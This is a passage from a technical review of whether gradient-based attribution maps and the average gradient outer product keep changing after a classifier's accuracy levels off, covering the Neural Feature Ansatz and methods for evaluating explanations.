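Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work by Murty and colleagues (2023) in which performance on unfamiliar kinds of data also kept rising after validation performance had levelled off. This improvement could matter more for explanations than robustness does. If a boat classifier begins to recognise boats on dry land, it has probably come to rely less on water, and a faithful map should shift from the water to the hull. Validation accuracy would not reflect the change if nearly all the boats in the validation set were afloat.

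## Feature-learning matrices late in training

$\operatorname{diag}(M)$ can only improve late in training if the AGOP keeps changing after accuracy levels off. If the Neural Feature Ansatz is right, the AGOP is tied to the network's weights, and knowing when the weights settle would help predict when attribution maps settle.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and the layer's neural feature matrix is $W^\top W$. Changing the input by a unit vector $z$ changes the product by $Wz$, whose squared length is $z^\top W^\top W z$, so the matrix shows which directions the layer amplifies. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) shows which directions affect the network's final output.

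The two can differ, because later layers may ignore part of what a layer passes on. Suppose the first layer doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, which gives a neural feature matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal. If the later layers use only the second input, the AGOP is zero everywhere except in the second diagonal entry. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that trained networks have no such mismatch:

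$$W^\top W \propto M^{\alpha} \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0$$

For an inner layer, $M$ uses the gradients with respect to that layer's input instead of the pixels.

Researchers test the ansatz with the cosine similarity between the two matrices. Writing $F$ for the neural feature matrix, it is

$$\rho(F, M) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(F^\top M)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(F^\top F)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(M^\top M)}}$$

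where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the matrices are proportional.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed the ansatz. According to *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, they observed that it held in a wide range of trained models, including convolutional and recurrent networks and transformers. They proved it only for two-layer linear networks, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and under special assumptions about the initial weights and the training.

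High similarity can also be weak evidence of learning. A layer that amplifies all directions equally has the identity matrix as its neural feature matrix, and that matrix has a similarity of 0.78 to a diagonal AGOP with entries 9 and 1. In the same paper's experiment with five linear layers, the similarity between the first layer's feature matrix and $M^{1/5}$ was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

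### How weights and gradients align

*Feature learning as alignment* traces the similarity to a simple decomposition. Let $h = Wx$ be the layer's output before its activation function. The chain rule then gives

$$M = W^\top K W, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x^{(s)})}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial f(x^{(s)})}{\partial h}^{\top}$$

The matrix $K$ describes how the rest of the network responds to the layer's output. If $K$ were the identity, $M$ would equal $W^\top W$. In trained networks $K$ can be far from the identity, so $M$ and $W^\top W$ are highly similar only if $W$ and $K$ align.

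The researchers tested this on a task where the correct answer is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1$ and the other inputs are irrelevant. After training, the similarity was 0.93. When they replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53.

Splitting the weights into their initial values and the changes since then shows how the alignment develops. The changes alone were closely aligned with $K$ from early in training. The full weights usually started out less aligned and caught up late, as the changes outgrew the initial values. This pattern appeared in fully connected networks, in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

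The similarity can therefore rise late in training without the features improving. For example, suppose a network with 64 inputs computes $f(x) = w x_1$ throughout training. Its first layer multiplies the first input by $w$ and passes the other 63 on unchanged, and its output layer gives those 63 zero weight. The similarity is 0.125 at $w = 1$, 0.90 at $w = 4$, and 0.99 at $w = 8$. At each of these values, 100% of the total of $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ is on the first input, so the attribution map does not improve as $w$ grows.

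The ansatz also connects the AGOP to neural collapse, in which the activations for images of one class become nearly identical. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* uses a model called Deep RFM, which builds its layers without gradient descent. At each layer, it fits a simple predictor, multiplies the data by the square root of that predictor's AGOP, and applies a random transformation. The multiplication shrinks directions that hardly affect the output relative to those that affect it more. For example, if the AGOP has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ move to $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the angle between them falls from 90 to 37 degrees. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, repeating these steps led to collapse, and the AGOP multiplication caused all of the shrinkage in differences between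 activations of the same class. In ordinary networks trained from small initial weights, most of this shrinkage came from the part of each weight matrix that the neural feature matrix describes. These experiments track collapse across layers, so they do not show that the AGOP keeps changing late in training.

### Exact results for linear networks

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* extends the two-layer proof to linear networks of any depth, with $f(x) = W_L \cdots W_1 x$. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. It also assumes balanced weights, which means that $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ for every pair of neighbouring layers. For two layers the calculation is short:

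$$M = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top) W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2$$

So $W_1^\top W_1 = M^{1/2}$. With $L$ layers, the same substitution gives $W_1^\top W_1 = M^{1/L}$, so the exponent depends on the depth.

Gradient flow preserves balance, so a network that starts balanced satisfies the ansatz exactly throughout training. This includes initialization, when its weights are random and it has learned nothing, so the ansatz can't be used to measure explanation quality.

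If the initial weights are unbalanced, gradient flow alone keeps them unbalanced. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time, so the ansatz holds in the limit. For plain gradient descent with small steps, $t$ is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance takes 50,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. That is 100 epochs at 500 steps per epoch, by which time accuracy may have levelled off. The proven bound on the distance between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $M^{1/L}$ shrinks $L$ times more slowly than the imbalance.

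Lowering the learning rate also slows the approach, and an optimiser such as Adam departs from gradient flow. The paper's experiments with several optimisers and weight decay rates support its theory.

### Where the ansatz fails

The same paper gives a nonlinear network that represents the correct function perfectly and still violates the ansatz. Take two inputs that are positive or negative with equal probability in all four combinations, and let the correct output be the sum of their positive parts. A network with two ReLU units computes this exactly, using one unit for each input. Then

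$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No positive power of $M$ is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails for every $\alpha$. The cosine similarity is still 0.89, so it can be fairly high even when the ansatz fails.

As the researchers point out, a wider network can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz. For example, adding a third unit with incoming weights of 1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 0 doesn't change the output, so $M$ stays the same, but $W^\top W$ becomes $4M$. Both networks have identical attribution maps for every input. The quality of a gradient map depends only on the function, but whether the ansatz holds also depends on how the weights represent that function.

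*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) studies a weaker condition, that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The two-unit network above meets this condition because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. Training does not always produce even this weaker alignment. In one set of experiments, the prediction error fell about a thousandfold, but the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active units did not shrink. Nyström also distinguishes stabilisation from alignment, since a matrix can stop changing while its mismatch is still above zero.

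### A relation that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with a relation they can prove. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input for training example $i$, $\nabla_h \ell_i$ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to $h_i$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. If training has reached a point where the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is zero, then

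$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top$$

At such a point, the weight decay term $\lambda W$ cancels the average loss gradient with respect to $W$. To prove the formula, multiply this balance equation by $W^\top$ and rearrange.

In a fully connected first layer, $h_i$ is the image itself. The diagonal entry for a pixel is then $-1/\lambda$ times the average product of the pixel's value and the loss gradient at that pixel. This resembles gradient-times-input attribution, applied to the loss instead of a logit. After convergence, a researcher could read this average from the weights.

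Before convergence, the two sides of the formula can differ greatly even when the predictions are good. Suppose a network has one weight $w$ and one training example, whose input and target are both 1, and the loss is $(w - 1)^2$ plus a weight decay term of $0.005w^2$. At $w = 0.9$, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 18. At $w = 0.98$, they are 0.96 and 3.92. They become equal at about $w = 0.995$. If correct classification only required an output above 0.5, the network would have achieved it long before then. This network satisfies the Neural Feature Ansatz from the start, since $M$ and $W^\top W$ both equal $w^2$.

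Convergence in this sense can happen well after accuracy saturates. Training without weight decay never satisfies the theorem's conditions. With cross-entropy loss, the logits of a network that fits its training data perfectly can also keep growing indefinitely.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the theorem on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with squared error and weight decay. At convergence, their formula generally matched the neural feature matrix better than the AGOP did. They also constructed degenerate training settings and proved that the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the neural feature matrix there. Their formula still holds in these settings.

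They explain why the ansatz usually succeeds by comparing the two formulas in a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples. For a common family of kernels, the AGOP and a matrix derived from the theorem are sums of the same terms, one for each pair of training examples, with different weights. They also used each formula to reweight a kernel method's inputs. Across 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem's formula, 85.1% with the AGOP and 83.7% without reweighting. On modular addition, both versions reached 100% test accuracy but learned different feature matrices, so perfect accuracy did not determine which matrix a model learned.

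### Feature learning during a loss plateau

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, provides direct evidence that the AGOP can improve while the training loss does not. Kumar trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose output depends on only a few directions in the input. In the 15 settings that Kumar examines most closely, the input has 100 values, the teacher uses between 4 and 20 directions, and the student has 50 hidden units and fixed output weights. Because the teacher's directions are known, Kumar can compare the AGOP's leading eigenvectors with them at every checkpoint. The comparison uses the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so growth in the outputs does not affect it.

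The student learns with an exact form of Muon, an optimiser that keeps the directions in the gradient but makes them all equally strong, so its steps do not shrink near a minimum. After a short initial period, the loss jumps up on one step and down on the next for thousands of steps. Its average stays level or rises while the weights keep moving.

In 29 of Kumar's 33 settings, the AGOP's alignment with the teacher's worst-aligned direction was still improving in the second half of training, and in the other four it had settled by the midpoint. In three settings with at least 16 teacher directions, the squared cosine for that direction still ended below 0.2, so the student had not recovered every direction.

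Late in training with ReLU teachers, 83–90% of the AGOP's total lay in the teacher's directions, compared with only 29–50% of the squared weights. The neural feature matrix was therefore not proportional to the AGOP, though Kumar did not test other powers of the AGOP. Tracking only the weights would have underestimated what the student had learned. The gap may be partly due to Muon, which treats directions equally. With 8 teacher directions and 50 hidden units, ideally only about 16% of each squared update falls in the teacher's directions.

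This plateau is in the training loss of a regression task, and the student could still do much better, whereas a classifier whose accuracy has saturated has nearly finished learning. In the six cleanest ReLU settings, projecting the weights onto the AGOP's leading directions and refitting the output layer gave a loss 5 to 11 times lower. A theorem in the same paper shows that the AGOP can recover the teacher's directions exactly, but the result applies to a plateau at the start of training, while the loss is still within 1% of its initial value.

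In deeper students, freezing every layer after the first kept the average loss within 5% in almost all runs while alignment rose considerably. The effect also depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent and Adam lowered the loss instead of holding it level. The momentum settings and the approximate version of Muon that Kumar tested also disrupted the effect. Katakam used Adam with a falling learning rate, so this mechanism probably does not explain that result.

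The linear models that Kumar analyses show a more general mechanism. An input that varies little contributes little to the loss, so its weight can stay wrong for a long time. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ a variance of 0.001. A linear model that ignores $x_2$ has a squared error of only 0.001. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.3, the error in the second weight takes about 1,700 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, compared with about one step for the first. As the model learns the second weight, the gradient map changes from marking one input to marking both equally, while the loss barely changes. However, an input that barely varies can rarely change a prediction, so the better map may be of little use to a reader.

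### Late changes in derivatives and filters

Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, tracked the derivatives of small classifiers throughout training. Each network had two inputs and 100 hidden units, and learned to separate two overlapping clouds of points centred on $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$. They measured how strongly the predicted probability depended on each input and on the product of the two inputs, and how much it curved, averaging each measure over the data. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

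In the simpler experiment, the two inputs are uncorrelated within each cloud. After about epoch 100, the loss did not visibly improve, but some of the derivatives kept changing. Klute and colleagues do not give the corresponding values for the best possible classifier, whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, but these values can be calculated because the distributions are known.

| Average size for $x_1$ | Epoch 120 | Epoch 1,000 | Best possible classifier |
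|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Curvature (half the second derivative) | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

Both values moved closer to the ideal while the loss looked flat. In this small case, a description of what the network had learned kept improving.

The other experiment gives the inputs a correlation of 0.5 in one cloud and −0.5 in the other. The best logit is then

$$\frac{4}{3}\left(x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 + \frac{1}{4}\right)$$

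which contains the product of the inputs as well as their sum. At epoch 120, the networks behaved almost as in the simpler experiment. They then came to rely more on the product, whose average coefficient rose from 0.104 at epoch 120 to 0.181 at epoch 1,000. The loss levelled off after about epoch 450, but only from about epoch 700 was the product reliably ranked above the individual inputs.

The gap of 250 epochs may partly reflect differences between runs. The product's coefficient varied most across networks at about epoch 450, so some networks had probably learned the product by then and others had not. Within a single run, the ranking may have settled closer to when the loss did. The measurements also use probabilities, and larger logits can raise the curvature of probabilities more than their slope. The study reports loss, so accuracy may have levelled off at a different time.

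The late change also would not improve a map built from $\operatorname{diag}(M)$. The two inputs are symmetric, so each gets half of the total for both the early logit, $x_1 + x_2$, and the ideal one. Only the off-diagonal entries change, from equal to the diagonal entries for the early logit to about 56% as large for the ideal one.

Changes in the first layer can also come late. In *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) trained 100 small convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 steps. They treated each first-layer filter, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, as a point in nine-dimensional space after removing differences in average value and magnitude. They then pooled the filters from all the networks, kept the 30% in the densest regions, and looked for rings in the cloud of points. For instance, filters that detect edges at every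 angle can form a ring, because turning an edge through a full circle returns it to its starting position.

One ring appeared after about 300 steps. A second appeared from step 6,000 onwards, after test accuracy had reached 99%. In 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the arrangement of the first-layer filters stayed essentially unchanged once accuracy levelled off at around step 10,000. Late change is therefore possible but does not always happen. However, the two experiments also used different optimisers, and only the CIFAR-10 networks had weight decay.

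The second ring doesn't show that the networks' explanations changed. Pooling makes it impossible to tell how many networks contributed to it, and Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues did not compute attribution maps. The neural feature matrix may not have changed much either, because filters spread evenly around a ring have the same matrix as the same number of equally long filters split equally between two points a quarter of a turn apart.

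### When a moving matrix gives a better explanation

Movement in the AGOP is an improvement only if it leads somewhere better. One natural destination is the expected gradient outer product, which replaces the network with the true target function $y(x)$ and the training set with the whole distribution of possible inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla y(x)\,\nabla y(x)^\top\right]$$

For a two-class problem, $y(x)$ can be the logit of the best possible classifier. In the five-input task from *Feature learning as alignment*, the matrix has a 2 in the diagonal entry for each of the five relevant inputs and zeros in the rows and columns of irrelevant inputs. The trained network's AGOP looked much the same. According to the paper, which cites Yuan and colleagues (2023), this resemblance appears once a network has learned enough about the target function. That condition does not specify a point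 in training.

A network can predict accurately and still have an average gradient outer product (AGOP) far from the target's. Suppose the target is $y = x$ and a network has learned $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, so its average squared slope, which is the AGOP in one dimension, is about 51 instead of 1. Later training could greatly improve the AGOP by smoothing out the ripple, or worsen it by adding ripples to fit mislabelled examples, with little effect on accuracy in either case. The AGOP approaches the target's matrix when the network's gradients, as well as its outputs, approach those of the target across the data.

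The data must also determine those gradients. If two pixels always have the same value, networks that rely on different ones have different AGOPs, and more data can't determine which AGOP is right. Photographs have many nearly redundant pixels, so if a network moves between such solutions late in training, its map may look different without being closer to a true answer.

Even when the AGOP approaches the target's matrix, a localisation score may fall. On the linear task of XAI-TRIS with Gaussian white noise, the best classifier weights every pixel of the T and the L equally and ignores the background. A network that moved towards it late in training would concentrate $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ on those eight pixels, as Katakam's claim requires. With correlated backgrounds, the best classifier also uses suppressor pixels outside the mask. If a network first uses only a signal pixel and then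 gives a suppressor pixel an equally large weight, the share of $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ inside the mask falls from 100% to 50%.

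## How late changes in explanations are measured

Any late improvement in an explanation is likely to be small, so whether researchers find one can depend on how they measure it. Before comparing explanation maps, they need to know that accuracy has stopped rising.

### Finding the plateau

Accuracy measured on a limited number of images has a sampling error. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the standard error is

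$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Katakam's network for CLEVR-XAI reached its best accuracy, 91.52%, on 990 validation images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. A network that slowly improved by a full point could therefore easily seem to have levelled off. Any improvement in its explanation maps during that time would have come while classification was still improving.

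Testing both checkpoints on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because only images whose outcome changes affect the comparison. Suppose that, on 990 images, the later checkpoint corrects 25 of the earlier one's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. The gain is 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 0.64, compared with about 1.25 if each checkpoint were tested on a different set of 990 images. A gain of that size could still be due to chance.

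A larger test set helps more. Researchers can generate as many XAI-TRIS images as they like. At 80% accuracy, testing on 160,000 images would reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points.

The plateau may also start at a different epoch in each run, so researchers have to identify its start from that run's accuracy curve. A suitable rule is to use the first epoch whose accuracy no later epoch beats by more than two standard errors. Researchers should choose the rule before they look at any maps, or they may pick the starting point that gives the clearest trend. Unlike Dhayalkar's median threshold, a fixed margin does not change when the run gets longer.

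### Comparing maps from different checkpoints

A fair comparison computes each map afresh on a fixed probe set of held-out images, so that early gradients don't carry over through a running average. Katakam's hook saves a snapshot every 100 training steps. If the snapshots include the number of images, subtracting one running sum from the next would recover the gradients collected in between.

The set of images being averaged can change even when the dataset does not. With the `only_correct` option, $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ gains an image whenever the network starts to classify it correctly. If the explanation targets the predicted class, the explained logit can also change. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) keeps the logit fixed in image classification by always explaining the correct class. Keeping only images that every checkpoint classifies correctly would fix both the images and the logit,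 but it would remove the difficult images, where late learning may matter most.

Some attribution methods add randomness of their own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that, on the two larger datasets, rerunning SHAP on the same model changed the explanations more than retraining the model with a new seed did. SmoothGrad also uses random noise, so researchers should use the same noise at every checkpoint.

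Maps also need a common scale, such as ranks or shares of the total, because growing logits enlarge the gradients. *Smooth Deep Saliency* shifts each map to zero mean and divides it by its mean absolute value before measuring its noise. For $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, scaling each image's gradient to length 1 before squaring also stops images with fast-growing logits from dominating the average.

Using probabilities instead of logits would make the problem worse. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, derive the gradient of a class probability as

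$$\nabla p_c = p_c\left(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\right)$$

With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p_c$ equals $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the difference between the two logit gradients. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.24 at a probability of 60% but only 0.0475 at 95%. After squaring, an image at 60% would count more than 25 times as much as an image at 95% with the same difference in logit gradients. Late in training, $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ would mostly describe the few images the network was still unsure about.

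The gradient map of a logit can change during training even when all the predictions stay the same. This happens if training adds the same function of the picture to every logit. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing the gradient removes this effect.

Two maps can also look similar because they explain the same picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared maps before and after randomising all of a network's weights. For LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of a picture, the edge patterns in the two maps still correlated at about 0.86, because the patches come from the picture. A similar correlation between two checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence about the network. Comparing each checkpoint with a randomised network would show how much similarity to expect from the picture alone.

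### Why kinds of score disagree

It is not always obvious which pixels a localisation mask should include. For CLEVR-XAI, Katakam replaced the original questions with a simpler task, deciding whether most objects in a scene are metal or rubber. The mask covers all the objects, which take up 16.2% of the pixels on average, while a mask of one object would cover about 2.3%. The larger mask suits the task better, but a network might recognise metal from a few bright reflections, and a faithful map would then cover only a small part of the mask.

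The scoring rule also matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) uses a box around each object for the pointing game, and a random point lands inside the box 61% of the time. That leaves little room for improvement, so the paper's main localisation score is the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline.

Deletion tests can give a very different result from localisation scores. On the multiplicative task of XAI-TRIS, Katakam reports these scores:

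| Method | mIoU (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.060 | 0.547 | 0.585 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.048 | 0.460 | 0.636 |
| AGOP-Local (plain gradient) | 0.090 | 0.462 | 0.634 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.204 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.337 | 0.453 | 0.621 |

AGOP-Global has seven times the mIoU of Integrated Gradients, but their deletion scores differ by only 0.007. Integrated Gradients has a worse mIoU than a random map but the best insertion score of the five. If two checkpoints differed in the same way as these two methods, a researcher using mIoU could report a sevenfold improvement while one using deletion reported almost none.

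The deletion test may be a poor fit for this task. If it erases pixels by setting them to zero, it barely changes the signal pixels, which the shape has already brought close to zero, so a map that ranks them first gains little. Alternatively, the network may depend on pixels outside the mask, in which case mIoU is the misleading score. Katakam gives no error bars, so the small differences in deletion and insertion may also be due to chance.

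Hesse and colleagues object to deletion tests because erased images are unlike the training data. To measure the effect of this mismatch, they erased the patch in each ImageNet image whose removal did the most damage, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After they fine-tuned the network on images with randomly erased patches, its accuracy on the damaged images was 54.0%. Much of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

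Medical images provide another example of disagreement. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour. One version had an extra training objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the picture when it is flipped or cropped. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, and the results are averages over five splits of the patients:

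| Score | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, but the three perturbation tests gave conflicting results. Akter and colleagues used only one seed, and the insertion and deletion scores varied between splits by about as much as they changed. They also cite evidence that a classifier can identify the tumours in this dataset from other parts of the scan. A faithful map might therefore fall mostly outside the tumour outline, so they recommend reporting localisation and faithfulness separately.

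Perturbation tests often disagree with one another too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing scores. The scores may not measure usefulness either. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the faithfulness scores tested were poor predictors of how much the maps helped people in practice.

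### Tests that retrain the network

Retraining tests are meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, researchers erase the pixels that an attribution map scores highest in each picture, then train a new network on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, the map must have marked important pixels. By this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than random maps.

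Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is partly to blame. Some methods give negative scores to features that count against a class. Wheels, for instance, may count against "car" because they are even stronger evidence for "lorry". ROAR erases the highest-scoring pixels first and leaves the wheels in place, so the new network can learn to recognise cars by them. Ranking pixels by absolute score prevents this, and the problem does not arise for $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, which is never negative.

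A second problem remains when several pixels carry the same information. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a checkpoint uses only the left one. Its map correctly marks the left pixel, but after ROAR erases that pixel, the new network reaches full accuracy using the right pixel, so the map gets a poor score. If a later checkpoint uses both pixels equally, its map marks both, and erasing them sharply lowers the new network's accuracy. The ROAR score would improve greatly even though both maps were faithful.

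Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and erasing the rest. In the example, both maps would then pass. They also offer versions that start from the explained network, which brings the test closer to the original checkpoint:

| Test | Pixels erased | Weights that change before scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Highest-scoring first | None |
| ROAR | Highest-scoring | All, in a new network |
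| KEAR (keep and retrain) | All but the highest-scoring | All, in a new network |
| KAFT (keep and fine-tune) | All but the highest-scoring | All, starting from the checkpoint |
| KAFT-C | All but the highest-scoring | Only the last layer, starting from the checkpoint |

ROAR and KEAR evaluate a new network, so the weights learned between epochs 85 and 100 affect the result only through the choice of pixels. KAFT-C is better for comparing checkpoints because it keeps every layer except the last. It is also about 100 times as fast as KEAR when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs.

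Hesse and colleagues suggest a test that divides each image into patches, erases one patch at a time and measures how far the logit falls. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch. Doubling every logit would not change the score, so the test does not depend on calibration and is suitable for comparing different networks.

Their version first fine-tunes each network for 30 epochs on pictures with randomly erased patches. This could remove the small differences between two late checkpoints. Including such pictures in training from the start would avoid the extra step, but the results would then apply only to networks trained that way.

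### Random differences between networks

Networks that differ only in their random seed can have very different gradient maps. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and the copies had similar accuracies, from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each validation picture, the researchers averaged the 30 maps and calculated the standard deviations around that average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the average map divided by the length of the map of standard deviations.

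The ratio $r$ also gives a rough estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. If the deviations are independent, the cosine similarity between the maps is about $r^2/(1+r^2)$.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio, CIFAR-10 | Signal-to-noise ratio, Imagenette | Estimated similarity of two maps, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
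| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 0.85 |

For every method except Grad-CAM, the noise was larger than the signal. Averaging maps from 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold. But the average map describes what such networks tend to learn from the data, not what any one of them uses.

The starting weights cause only part of the variation. In a separate comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. Most of the remaining variation must come from the random order of the training images. A network that keeps training at a constant learning rate might therefore keep changing its maps at random.

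Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness more carefully. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying either the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then compared the highest-scoring inputs of networks that predicted the same class. Different starting weights generally produced the least overlap on tabular data, but the effects of the three sources differed much less on images.

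The variation also depends on the class. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models for each task. When one class's sentences contained "John" and the other's contained "James", the explanations were almost identical across models. When a random word replaced "James", accuracy was still perfect, but the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7 because no particular word marked it.

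Maps for a whole dataset may be more stable than individual maps, which can vary across seeds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found that comparisons based on a dataset's region scores stayed stable across seeds. $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ might be stable for the same reason. Trends during training may also be easier to reproduce than final maps. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) tracked explanations while training networks to predict which targets immune cells recognise, and found similar trends for three seeds.

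Comparing early and late checkpoints from the same run removes much of the variation between seeds. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 across runs, but the change from the early to the late checkpoint has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Detecting an average improvement of 0.01 with 80% probability would then take just over 30 runs. If the early and late checkpoints came from separate runs, it would take more than 550 runs for each.

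### How much data gradient maps need

Gradient maps may also need more training data than accurate predictions do. In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia divided training sets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts and trained a network on each part for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10 test images, agreement between the networks fell as the parts became smaller, more sharply for the maps than for the predictions.

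They also prove an upper limit on the generalisation error of gradient maps. This error compares a network's maps with those of the best possible network, and measures how much larger the difference is on new images than on training images. The limit is larger than a standard one for classification by a factor of about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\gamma_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\lVert W_j\rVert_2$ is the most that layer $j$ can stretch its input, and $\gamma_j$ limits the slope and curvature of its activation function. If each product $\gamma_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2$ is 2, a four-layer network has a factor of $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30$.

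An upper limit on the error doesn't prove that maps need 30 times as much data, because the actual error may be far below that limit. The theorem also compares maps without normalising them, so the limit grows with the weights even if the pattern in the map stays the same.

Choi and Farnia found almost perfect agreement between the Grad-CAM maps of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They attribute this to the additional data. Starting from the same ImageNet weights could also contribute, because Woerl and colleagues found that shared starting weights alone make maps more consistent.

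Later studies support a link between data and stability. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) proves that a method's generalisation error is no larger than its stability error, which measures how much its saliency maps change when one training example changes. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, on the smaller datasets, retraining generally affected explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. In an extreme case, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select important biological measurements in corals. With only 13 samples, the selections from different seeds overlapped no more than random ones would.

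Longer training adds no data, so a late change may bring the map closer to a real pattern or to accidents of the training set. Training two networks on separate halves of the data would help to distinguish these possibilities. If their maps become more alike during the plateau, the networks are probably converging on a real pattern, but if the maps grow apart, each network may be fitting its own examples.

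### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could start with XAI-TRIS, using white-noise backgrounds to keep suppressor pixels from distorting the mask scores. After a small pilot to estimate the variation, they could train about 30 networks at a constant learning rate for 1,000 epochs, far beyond the point where accuracy levels off.

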